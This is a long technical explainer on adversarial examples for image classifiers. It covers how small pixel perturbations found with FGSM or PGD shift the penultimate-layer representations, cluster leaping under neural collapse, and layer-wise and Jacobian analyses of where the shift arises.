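# Why small input changes can produce large shifts in the last layers of a neural network, and what this means for robustness

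## Networks, layers and small changes: the terms needed

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as dog, lorry or ship. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are called weights, and a computer adjusts them using labelled pictures until the network's outputs match the labels. On the easier benchmarks, a good network correctly labels well over 90% of new pictures. But a change too small for a person to notice can make the same network mislabel almost any of those pictures, often with high confidence.

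Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered this and named such pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label, and succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Security researchers were working on a similar problem. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to evade several kinds of classifier, including neural networks.

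### From pixels to a label

A photograph of a dog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, measures 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The image file stores each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the scale used for pixel changes below.

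The numbers enter the first hidden layer. Each hidden layer computes many weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and sends the results, called its activations, to the next layer. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. A network can have a handful of hidden layers or more than a hundred. The last hidden layer is the network's penultimate layer, and its activations form a vector φ(x), called the representation of the image x. In ResNet-18, a widely used design, this vector has 512 entries.

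Only one linear step remains. Each class y has its own weight vector w_y, with one weight for each entry of the representation, and Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, write the score of the class as

f_y(x) = ⟨w_y, φ(x)⟩,

which means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. (Many networks also add a constant for each class.) These scores, or logits, make up the final layer. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If there were only three classes, scores of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for ship would become 88%, 12% and just under 1%. The network's answer is the class with the highest score, and the gap to the runner-up, here 2, is the margin.

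"A shift in the final layer" can therefore mean a shift in the representation or a shift in the scores. Here it means the representation, unless the text names the scores. The two can come apart. Subtracting one score from another gives

f_z(x) − f_y(x) = ⟨w_z − w_y, φ(x)⟩,

so only movement along the direction w_z − w_y affects the contest between classes z and y. Ten classes supply at most nine independent directions of this kind. A representation with 512 entries can travel a long way in the other 503 and leave every margin as it was. It can also flip the label with a fairly short move, if the move runs straight along w_z − w_y, and Roth and his co-authors prove that an attacker who could edit the representation directly would do best to push in exactly that direction. Real attackers have to work through the pixels.

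### How small is a small change?

A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes, one for each pixel value, that someone adds to the image. It counts as small if its norm is no larger than a chosen limit ε, called the budget. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

For CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which means no value may change by more than eight of the 255 steps. The longest perturbation this allows changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 and has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Researchers who set an ℓ2 budget directly tend to choose a lower limit. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255, or about 0.50, for ℓ2. But an attacker may concentrate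 an ℓ2 budget on a few values, and 0.50 is enough to move one colour value of one pixel across half its range.

These lengths are short compared with the distances between photographs. Roth and colleagues compared the distance from a perturbed image to its original with the distance to the nearest other image in the collection. At a budget of 8/255 the ratio averaged 0.075, so the nearest other image was roughly thirteen times as far away. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, almost all of their attacks succeeded with a budget of only 2/255.

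Both norms are rough stand-ins for what people see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values by large amounts without anyone noticing. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the attacker's options more generally, as a set S of allowed perturbations that ought to capture visual similarity. The paper uses the ℓ∞ limit in its experiments and leaves better notions of similarity to future work. The limit on perturbations applies only to the pixels. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) points out that no comparable limit holds for the activations inside the network.

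### Searching for a harmful perturbation

Random allowed perturbations are rarely harmful, so attackers use gradients to find ones that are. They start with the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network with weights θ does badly on image x with correct label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. For the dog at 88%, the loss is 0.13; at 12%, it would be 2.1.

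A gradient is a table of sensitivities. The input gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL, has 3,072 entries, one for each pixel value. If the entry for some red value is 0.4, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.004. The parameter gradient has one entry for each weight. Backpropagation computes both gradients efficiently by working backwards through the layers with the chain rule. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attack adjusts the pixels to raise the loss with the weights fixed. Both gradients are reliable only for small steps, because the sensitivities change as the pixels or weights do.

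Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the simplest attack on this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each sensitivity, +1 or −1. Every pixel value then moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacker can ignore the sizes because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so changing a weakly influential pixel doesn't reduce how much a more influential one can change. The attack requires computing only one gradient.

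Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and consults a fresh gradient before each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. Su and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Four steps in a constant direction take a value to its limit, and the other six let the search reverse direction wherever the sensitivity has changed sign. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker puts that label into the loss and subtracts the step. Attacks can also work without labels. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) replace the loss with the distance between the altered image's activations at a chosen layer and those of another image, and search for the perturbation that makes this distance as small as possible.

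PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated points with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better. Their experiments can't rule out a few isolated, far worse points that such searches miss.

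An adversarial example is an image x + δ, where the attacker has chosen δ within the budget to make the network err. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A stronger attack may exist, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. This is one reason to use a common test. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used benchmark of this kind, runs a fixed suite of attacks called AutoAttack on every network it ranks. An undefended network that Roth and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 96.2% of clean images but only 2.6% under PGD at 8/255, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing.

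### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the images as they are:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ],

where E denotes the average over images and their labels. Nothing in this formula concerns the neighbourhood of an image. Mądry and colleagues put the neighbourhood in:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attack, which finds the most damaging allowed perturbation of each image for the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights for which even that perturbation does little damage. In practice, the computer runs PGD on a small batch of images, updates the weights once on the perturbed versions, and then runs PGD on the next batch with the new weights. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations, compared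 with one in standard training. The earlier method of Goodfellow and colleagues needed less computation because it used a single FGSM step. It gave equal weight to the clean and perturbed versions of each image.

Roth and colleagues ran the same tests on an adversarially trained version of the CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy had fallen to 2.6%. This version scored 55.2%, but its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, about nine points lower than the original network's.

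### Measuring a shift in the representation

The raw distance between φ(x) and φ(x + δ) means little on its own. If we multiply all the weights and constants that feed the penultimate layer of a ReLU network by ten and divide the final weights by ten, every score stays the same but every distance between representations grows tenfold. A useful measure therefore has to compare the shift with another quantity in the same network.

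One such comparison uses the spread of a class. Sabour and colleagues divide the distance between an altered image and its original by the average distance between two images of the original's class. If the ratio is 1, an altered photograph of a dog lies as far from the original as one dog photograph typically lies from another. A ratio well above 1 means that the perturbation has moved the image much farther than the typical distance between two dog photographs.

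The angle between a shifted representation and the centre of a class measures how closely the representation points towards that class. The centre is the average representation of the class's images, and the average over all classes is subtracted from both vectors before the angle is measured. Su and colleagues use such angles to compare the class centres of clean images with those of perturbed ones. Their networks have reached neural collapse, a state late in training in which the representations of each class gather at one point and the points lie at equal angles to one another. With C classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/(C − 1). For ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, so a representation that jumps from one class to another turns by about that much.

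Another way to measure the shift is to find the images whose representations lie closest to φ(x + δ) and check what they depict. Sabour and colleagues take the three nearest neighbours of the altered image and count how many are also among the three nearest neighbours of the picture it imitates. They chose ranks rather than distances because images are densely packed in some regions of the representation and sparse in others, so the same distance can mean different things in different places.

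The measures can give different results. A representation can move far from its class into a region with hardly any images. In a crowded region, even a short move can replace all of a representation's neighbours.

### Chosen changes and random ones

In 2013 experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues altered the training images by about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) and made two small networks misclassify all of them. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, a larger change, caused no errors in either network. *DAFAR* (2021), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, reports how far 1,000 MNIST images moved on average in the deep layers of a network. Random noise of strength 0.3, which is plainly visible, moved them 36. The attacks FGSM and PGD, at the same strength, moved them 103 and 96, almost three times as far.

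Part of this gap is expected, because random noise pushes about as many pixel values in the harmless direction as in the harmful one, and most of the effects cancel. This explains why noise has little effect, but not why a change of at most eight steps out of 255 per pixel value can make a network that recognises dogs so well mistake one for a cat. Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews several rival theories before adding its own. For the last layers, the more specific question is why chosen changes move the representation so much further than random changes of the same size.

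## How far the last layers move, and where the movement begins

Sabour and colleagues used their label-free attack to measure how far a small change to an image can move its representation. They paired a source image, such as a photo of a car, with an unrelated guide image, such as a photo of a dog, and searched for an image that people still see as the car but whose representation in the network is close to the dog's.

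### Copying another image's representation

If I_s is the source and I_g the guide, the search solves

minimise over I: ‖φ_k(I) − φ_k(I_g)‖² subject to ‖I − I_s‖∞ < ε,

where φ_k(I) is the vector of activations at layer k. In most of the experiments ε was 10/255 and k was the penultimate layer of Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 whose representation has 4,096 entries.

The labels changed too, although the search does not use them. In a test on 100 random pairs, none of the altered images kept the source's class, and 95% took the guide's. On five other networks, between 97% and 100% took the guide's class.

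A short move in the right direction is enough to change a label, so distances show the size of the shift better than label changes do. Sabour and colleagues measured these distances on over 20,000 pairs, which combined 20 source images with guides from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In 92% of the pairs, the altered image lay farther from its source than two images of the source's class typically lie from each other. The altered images also moved towards their guides. With ε at 5/255, the average remaining distance to the guide was 32% of the original distance between source and guide, and at 10/255 it was 12%.

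The nearest-neighbour test gave similar results. In 71% of 100 pairs on Caffenet, the altered image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours, and in 95% they shared at least two. On GoogLeNet, a deeper network, the figures were 87% and 100%. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the real images around each guide, and the altered image fitted it well. Images from an ordinary label attack did not fit the distribution around their nearest neighbour well, and they lay farther from that neighbour. So an attacker who wants only a wrong label tends to produce a less natural representation than one who imitates the representation of a real image.

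The copying attack often failed on low-resolution pictures and hand-drawn characters unless the budget was so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed at the penultimate layer of a Caffenet fine-tuned on photographic styles. The attack relies on more than the network's slope at the source image. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, the search never reduced the representation's distance from the guide below about 80% of its original value.

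These figures show what an attacker can do by aiming at the representation itself. Most attackers aim at the label, and then the move seems to be shorter. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, altered each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images ten times, towards the ten classes the networks considered least likely. They measured the results at the last convolutional layer, close to the end of the network. (A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the image.)

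On ResNet-18, an altered image lay on average 1.34 times as far from real images of its own class as those images lay from one another. Its distance to real images of the target class was 0.76 times the usual distance between the two classes. The figures were similar for VGG-16 (1.26 and 0.73), and for AlexNet they were 1.07 and 0.80. The altered images had left the normal range of their class and moved part of the way toward the target class. Dong and colleagues penalised the ℓ2 length of the perturbation instead of setting a fixed limit on its size, and they attacked all three networks at once, so their distances are not directly comparable with those of the copying attack.

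### From one class centre to another

It is hard to say exactly where an altered image has landed when there are 1,000 classes and the representations are widely scattered. Su and colleagues used a simpler setting. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs (passes through the training images), continuing long after both had stopped making errors on those images. The networks reached neural collapse, with each class gathered at its own centre and the centres 96.4 degrees apart. In this state, the centres are also equally far from their common average, and each class's weight vector w_c in the final layer points in the same direction as its centre. The network's output is therefore the class whose centre is nearest to the representation.

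Earlier researchers had suggested that such an orderly arrangement would help against attacks. Su and colleagues tested this by running PGD at 8/255 on the training images. The networks misclassified every perturbed image, though they had classified all the originals correctly. The arrangement disappeared when the researchers grouped the perturbed images by their true class, but most of it returned when they grouped them by the class the network now assigned. For example, the average representation of the images newly labelled "cat" pointed almost exactly towards the centre of the clean cat images. They describe the deviation as very small, and compare an angle of 11.4 degrees with the 96.4 degrees between centres. They call the effect cluster leaping.

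There is a geometric reason to expect this result, although they find it surprising because the attack only pushes an image away from its correct class and the loss specifies no target class. In a collapsed network, the weight vectors line up with the class centres, so w_z − w_y, the most efficient direction for raising the score of class z over class y, is also the direction from centre y to centre z. An efficient attack that starts at one centre will therefore move straight towards another.

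The perturbed images share a direction with their new class much more than they share a position with it, so their landing is less precise than the word "leap" suggests. An untargeted attack sends many images to some classes and few to others, which distorts the averages, so Su and colleagues also ran a targeted attack in a circle, pushing class 1 towards class 2, class 2 towards class 3 and so on. Every attack succeeded, and the new class averages were again at equal angles to one another. But the averages lay at unequal distances from the middle, and the images around each one scattered instead of gathering at a point.

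Random noise left the arrangement of the representations hardly distinguishable from that of the clean images. Su and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every pixel value, which gave the noise about the same ℓ2 length as the longest perturbation the attack could use. Under attack, by contrast, the disruption to the arrangement grew steadily as the budget rose from 2/255 to 4/255 and 8/255. Results on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet were consistent with these.

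Adversarial training removed the large shift in the last layers, at least on the training images. Su and colleagues trained networks on perturbed images until the networks classified all of them correctly. The class centres of the perturbed images then coincided with those of the clean images, although the perturbed images were still somewhat more scattered around them. The angle between the clean and perturbed centres grew early in training and shrank towards zero only later.

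A robust network may collapse its clean and perturbed images onto the same tightly packed centres, but it does not have to. TRADES, another method that produces robust networks, trains on clean images with the usual loss and adds a penalty whenever the output probabilities for a perturbed image differ from those for the original. In these experiments, it fitted the training data just as well as adversarial training, but the representations did not collapse. By the measures Su and colleagues used, they were roughly ten times farther from collapse than after adversarial training.

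A more serious limit on all these results is that neural collapse occurs on the training images and not on the test images, as other researchers had already reported and Su and colleagues confirmed. Adversarially trained networks depart from it even more on test images than standard ones do, and they classified fewer than 40% of the perturbed test images correctly. The clean jump from one point to another therefore describes images the network has already fitted perfectly. The network's representations of new images are more loosely clustered even before any perturbation. The partial moves that Dong and colleagues measured on validation images are probably a better guide to how new images behave, though their networks and attack were different.

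### Large random changes

Su and colleagues compared noise and attacks of about the same length. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, made the noise much longer. For each test image, they looked for the smallest perturbation along the gradient that changed the label. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long in ℓ2 norm. They counted an image as sensitive to noise if any of the 2,000 changed its label.

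| Test images | Vulnerable to an attack | Of these, sensitive to noise up to 2× as long | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

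The rows for the three smaller collections come from networks that distinguish between two classes, and each figure in those rows is the median over several pairs of classes. The ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes.

The test favors noise, since one success in 2,000 tries is enough. Even so, noise five times as long as the attack failed on about 97% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images. Noise ten times as long succeeded on about 41% of them but almost always failed on ImageNet. ImageNet images have 150,528 pixel values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, so this difference fits a theorem in the same paper that the chance of a random perturbation crossing a nearby flat boundary between two classes falls exponentially with the number of input values.

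Sutton and colleagues recorded labels, not representations, so noise that left the label unchanged may still have moved the representation a good deal in directions that hardly affect the scores. Su and colleagues' measurements make this less likely for noise about as long as the attack, because that noise left their class arrangement almost intact. For noise five or ten times as long, the table shows only that the movement rarely took the representation across a class boundary.

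So a network can pass a demanding noise test and still be vulnerable to attack on nearly every image. Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with large random noise. This did little to protect them from attacks, and their accuracy dropped sharply.

### Encoders that serve many tasks

Many current systems use a general image encoder instead of training a classifier from scratch. The encoder outputs only a representation, also called an embedding, which other programs use to search, sort or describe pictures. CLIP is an encoder trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings, while DINOv2 learns from images alone. If a perturbation changes the embedding, every program built on the encoder receives the changed version.

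Perturbations designed to fool other networks also shift CLIP's embeddings. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, attacked four ordinary classifiers and passed the perturbed images through CLIP. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class image collection, the embeddings shifted measurably even when the allowed perturbation was small. The distance between the average clean and average perturbed embeddings grew steadily as the allowed perturbation increased.

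The shift was also consistent enough to help detect attacks. Krakover and colleagues scored each image by how close it lay to the point that perturbed embeddings drift towards. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation, this simple score reached 94 for FGSM and 89 for PGD at 8/255. It reached only about 67 for DeepFool and about 66 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction.

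Here the perturbed images drift together towards a common region, whereas in cluster leaping an image of a dog moves to where images of cats lie. Krakover and colleagues built their final detector by comparing images with phrases such as "An image with noise", and they cite earlier findings that ordinary noise also changes CLIP's embeddings. So part of the shift probably reflects the grainy texture of the perturbations, regardless of the attacker's target class.

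CLIP's embedding of an attacked image may be surprisingly stable. When a little random noise n is added to an image, the embedding moves by approximately J·n, where the Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every embedding entry with respect to every pixel value. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) argues that this product is smaller at an attacked image than at a clean one, and calls the attacked image "falsely stable". If that is right, an adversarial example for CLIP is not so fragile that any disturbance would undo the attack. The argument holds only to first order, so it covers only small noise.

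There is still little evidence comparing encoders directly. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) measured last-layer shifts on 15 pairs of clean and adversarial images, using encoders that divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each. The average cosine distance between clean and perturbed patch vectors was 0.13 to 0.18 in DINOv2 (an angle of roughly 30 to 35 degrees) and about 0.05 in a small version of CLIP (about 18 degrees). The paper attributes CLIP's lower figure to this version's coarse grid of 7 by 7 patches, compared with 37 by 37 for DINOv2, so the figure does not show that CLIP is more robust. Fifteen pairs are also too few to rank the encoders.

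Better evidence that standard encoders measure similarity differently from people comes from a common test. People see a reference picture and choose which of two others is more like it, and researchers check whether the chosen picture's embedding is also closer to the reference's. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, a 2025 paper on such tests, applied adversarial training to CLIP encoders with a budget of 4/255. The encoders' agreement with people on unperturbed images rose by 3% to 7%. Training them to keep an image's embedding stable under invisible changes therefore also brought their distances between different images closer to human judgement.

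### Where along the network the shift begins

Earlier layers look much less disturbed. Su and colleagues built a simple classifier on each layer of their standardly trained CIFAR-10 networks. Each classifier averages the activations of each class over the clean training images and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. On early layers, these classifiers labelled about 40% of the perturbed images correctly, although the full network got none of the perturbed training images right. At those layers, perturbed images also clustered by class about as well as clean ones.

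*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports on a ResNet-152 pretrained on another dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When an attack changed the network's final answer, the representations at early and intermediate layers stayed largely faithful to the original class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) describe an experiment of the same design in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They trained a linear probe on each layer, a small linear classifier that takes the layer's activations as input, while keeping the network fixed. Then they attacked the full network at 8/255. The probes lost little accuracy until the very last layers, and the probability of the attacker's target class rose only there. By this test, an image of a dog that the network labels "car" still has mostly dog-like activations through most of the layers.

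One reading is that the damage arises late, when the last few layers discard sound evidence from the early layers. Another is that the attack never targeted the early layers. PGD changes the pixels to alter the final scores. Its objective doesn't include the output of a probe on the tenth layer, so that output may not have changed.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan separated the two by attacking the probes directly, one layer at a time, with the same budget. Accuracy fell to zero at whichever layer they attacked, including the earliest, so the early layers are not robust in themselves. The 40% accuracy that Su and colleagues found on early layers and the high accuracy of the intermediate probes were both measured under attacks on something other than those layers.

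The evidence partly supports the late-damage reading. An attack on one layer mostly affected nearby layers. The layers fell roughly into early, middle and late groups, and fooling one group generally did not fool the others. Fooling all three at once might therefore be harder. But this separation doesn't hold for every network and attack. *LAFEAT*, a paper on attacks through hidden layers, shows a case where attacking a network's 17th layer scrambled activations throughout the network and made the final answer wrong. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence that combines the predictions of many layers, but an adapted attack described in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 4% without exceeding the 8/255 perturbation limit.

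Probes and nearest-centre classifiers detect a change only when it alters the class they assign. A finer measure shows that the perturbation's effect builds up from the first layers. In a ReLU network, many units output zero for any given image, and the rest are active. Sabour and colleagues counted the units that were active for both an altered image and its source, as a percentage of those active for either.

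| Caffenet layer | Label attack | Copying attack |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 94% | 78% |
| Third | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth | 70% | 33% |
| Penultimate layer | 39% | 12% |

The label attack changed 6% of the pattern at the first layer, 30% at the fifth, and well over half at the penultimate layer, with no sudden jump near the end. The two columns do not compare perturbations of equal size, because the label attack is designed to find the smallest change that works, while the copying attack may use its whole budget. The table also lacks figures for random noise, so it can't show how much of the early change is specific to attacks.

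Later layers are also easier to steer when an attacker targets them directly. With a perturbation of 10/255, the copying attack left 12% of the original distance to the guide at the penultimate layer. When it targeted the second convolutional layer, it left 66%, and even a visible perturbation of 25/255 left 45%. Attacks can still reduce an early probe to zero accuracy, because fooling a linear probe requires crossing a boundary rather than matching every activation of a guide.

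Even without training, a network's layered structure can make late representations easier to move than early ones. Sabour and colleagues repeated the copying attack on Caffenets with random weights. When the weights were orthonormal, which keeps the connections from duplicating one another, the attack again left 12% at the penultimate layer and 78% at the second convolutional layer. With ordinary random weights, it left 26% and 81%. But late representations in a random network carry no learned information about classes, so these results can't explain why the movement in a trained network changes its classification from dog to cat.

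Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, place the weakness in the early layers, at the opposite end of the network from the workshop paper. They divided VGG and ResNet networks into six blocks, reset some of the blocks and retrained only those. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made a network robust only if it included the early blocks. When they retrained just the first two blocks of a robust network in the standard way, the robustness disappeared, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. On ImageNet, the middle blocks mattered as well.

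The experiment shows that protection has to include the early layers, but this doesn't mean the error originates there. Later layers receive only what the early layers pass on, so if the early activations change a lot in response to the perturbation, retraining the later layers may not undo the effect.

Siddiqui and Breuel also plotted activation vectors from clean and attacked images together using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map. The two groups already differed substantially after the first block, and after the fourth they hardly overlapped. t-SNE can exaggerate separation, so the gaps in the map don't measure distance. Still, the early difference seems to conflict with the results of Su and colleagues, who found clean and attacked images equally well clustered at early layers.

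Su and colleagues measured how images cluster around their class averages, while Siddiqui and Breuel compared the whole range of activation vectors, regardless of class. A small, systematic disturbance at an early layer can be clear in the second comparison and still leave most images nearest to the same class average. The counts of shared active units show that the disturbance grows through the later layers. In an attack on the final scores, it grows in the direction of another class.

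## What the gradients say about the size of the shift

In a ReLU network, the weights determine how far a small perturbation can move the representation. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. If a perturbation is too small to switch any unit on or off, the layers up to the penultimate one together act on it as a single matrix.

### A network with two pixels

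Take an "image" with two pixel values, x = (1, 1), and a network with two weight matrices, written row by row:

W₁ = [[3, −2], [−2, 3]] and W₂ = [[1, −1], [1, 1]].

The first layer computes W₁x = (3 − 2, −2 + 3) = (1, 1). Both values are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. The second layer, which has no ReLU here, maps them to the representation h = φ(x) = (1 − 1, 1 + 1) = (0, 2).

Raising the first pixel by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 changes the first layer's output to (1.5, 0.5) and the representation to (1, 2), a shift of length 1. Raising both pixels by 0.1 changes the representation to (0, 2.2), a shift of only 0.2. The two perturbations have the same ℓ2 length, about 0.14, but the first moves the representation five times as far. The difference comes from the first layer, where each unit weighs one pixel by 3 and the other by −2, so the effects mostly cancel when the pixels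 rise together and add up when they move in opposite directions.

The same calculation works for a network of any depth. If D₁ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit of the first layer and a 0 for each inactive one, and the other layers have similar matrices, then

Δh ≈ Jδ, where J = W_k D_{k−1} W_{k−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁.

J is the Jacobian of the representation with respect to the pixels. In the example both units are active, so J = W₂W₁ = [[5, −5], [1, 1]]. Multiplying J by (0.1, −0.1) gives (1, 0), the shift found above.

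The formula is exact until a unit switches on or off. With a perturbation of (0.3, −0.3), J predicts a representation of (3, 2). But the second unit's input falls to −0.5, so ReLU sets its output to zero and the true representation is (2.5, 2.5). In a network with many thousands of units, almost any perturbation switches some of them, so Jδ is only an approximation.

The accuracy of the linear approximation depends on the attacker's goal. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) found that first-order predictions closely matched how much imperceptible attacks raised the loss. But the copying attack of Sabour and colleagues stalled far from its target when they replaced the network with its linear approximation. Copying a representation requires matching thousands of activations at once, whereas raising a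 loss only requires increasing one number. The Jacobian is therefore a good guide to how easily an image's representation starts to move, but not to where a determined attacker can take it.

### Chosen and random directions

Every matrix stretches some directions more than others. It's always possible to find perpendicular input directions that the matrix sends to perpendicular output directions, and the stretching factors along them are the matrix's singular values. For J in the example they are 7.07, along (1, −1), and 1.41, along (1, 1). The largest singular value is the operator norm, ‖J‖op, and it sets the largest shift that a perturbation of a given ℓ2 length can cause:

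largest ‖Δh‖ = ‖J‖op · ‖δ‖.

A perturbation in a random direction spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all d input directions. It therefore causes a typical (root mean square) shift of

typical ‖Δh‖ = (‖J‖F / √d) · ‖δ‖.

Here ‖J‖F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J or, equivalently, of its squared singular values. In the example it is √52, or 7.21, and dividing by √2 gives 5.10. A random perturbation typically produces a shift 72% as large as the worst one does, because with only two pixels a random direction tends to have a large component along the most sensitive direction.

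A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If J had a single non-zero singular value, the worst perturbation would move the representation √3072, or about 55, times as far as a typical random one of the same size. ResNet-18's representation has 512 entries, so J has at most 512 non-zero singular values. If all 512 were equal and non-zero, the worst perturbation would still move the representation √(3072/512), or about 2.4, times as far. The gap between the worst and typical random perturbations grows as the singular values become more unequal.

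For a single number such as a loss or a margin, J has only one row, the input gradient, and the ratio is exactly √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state that, for any norm, the largest first-order increase in the loss within a budget ε is ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. For an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is the gradient's ordinary length. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because the attacker can move every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, as FGSM does.

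The √d ratio also provides a check on how flat the boundaries between classes are. If the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image were perfectly flat, random noise ten times as long as the shortest attack would typically cover 10/55 of the distance to it, and even the best of 2,000 tries would cover only about 60%. Yet with 2,000 tries per image, noise of up to that length changed the label for 41% of the vulnerable images that Sutton and colleagues tested. So the boundary isn't flat over such distances, and the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the effect of large noise.

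### Multiplying the layers' norms

The Jacobian changes from image to image because different units are active, but a limit that holds for every image is easy to compute. ReLU never moves two values farther apart, so no layer can stretch a perturbation by more than the operator norm of its weight matrix. The product of these norms is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, meaning that the output change divided by the input change can't exceed it for any pair of inputs.

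Szegedy and colleagues computed the norms for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The five convolutional layers had norms of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the next two layers had norms of 3.12 and 4. Their product limits how much a change in the pixels can grow by the penultimate layer to a factor of about 198,000, ignoring the network's normalisation steps. The final map to the scores has a norm of 4, which raises the limit to nearly 800,000.

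The true stretch is usually much smaller than this product. The two are equal only if the direction in which each layer's output has grown most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. This holds in the two-pixel example because W₂ rotates its input and stretches every direction equally. The norms of W₁ and W₂ are 5 and 1.41, and their product, 7.07, equals the operator norm of J.

If we replace W₂ with [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has a norm of 2, the product of the norms rises to 10. But the new matrix maps the direction (1, −1), which W₁ stretches by 5, to zero. The combined matrix therefore has a norm of only 2, so the bound is five times too high. Inactive units also loosen the bound. With the original W₂ and the image (1, 0), the second unit of the first layer is inactive, and the norm of J falls from 7.07 to 5.10 while the bound doesn't change.

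Szegedy and colleagues warned that a small bound guarantees that no adversarial examples exist within some distance, but a large bound doesn't show that any do. They still concluded from the value of 2.75 that instability can appear as early as the first convolutional layer. A modest stretch can become a large shift if later layers keep multiplying it, since a factor of 1.5 per layer becomes about 58 after ten layers. That would fit the gradual loss of shared active units that Sabour and colleagues measured, and it doesn't require an unusually sensitive layer near the end.

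### From pixels to weights

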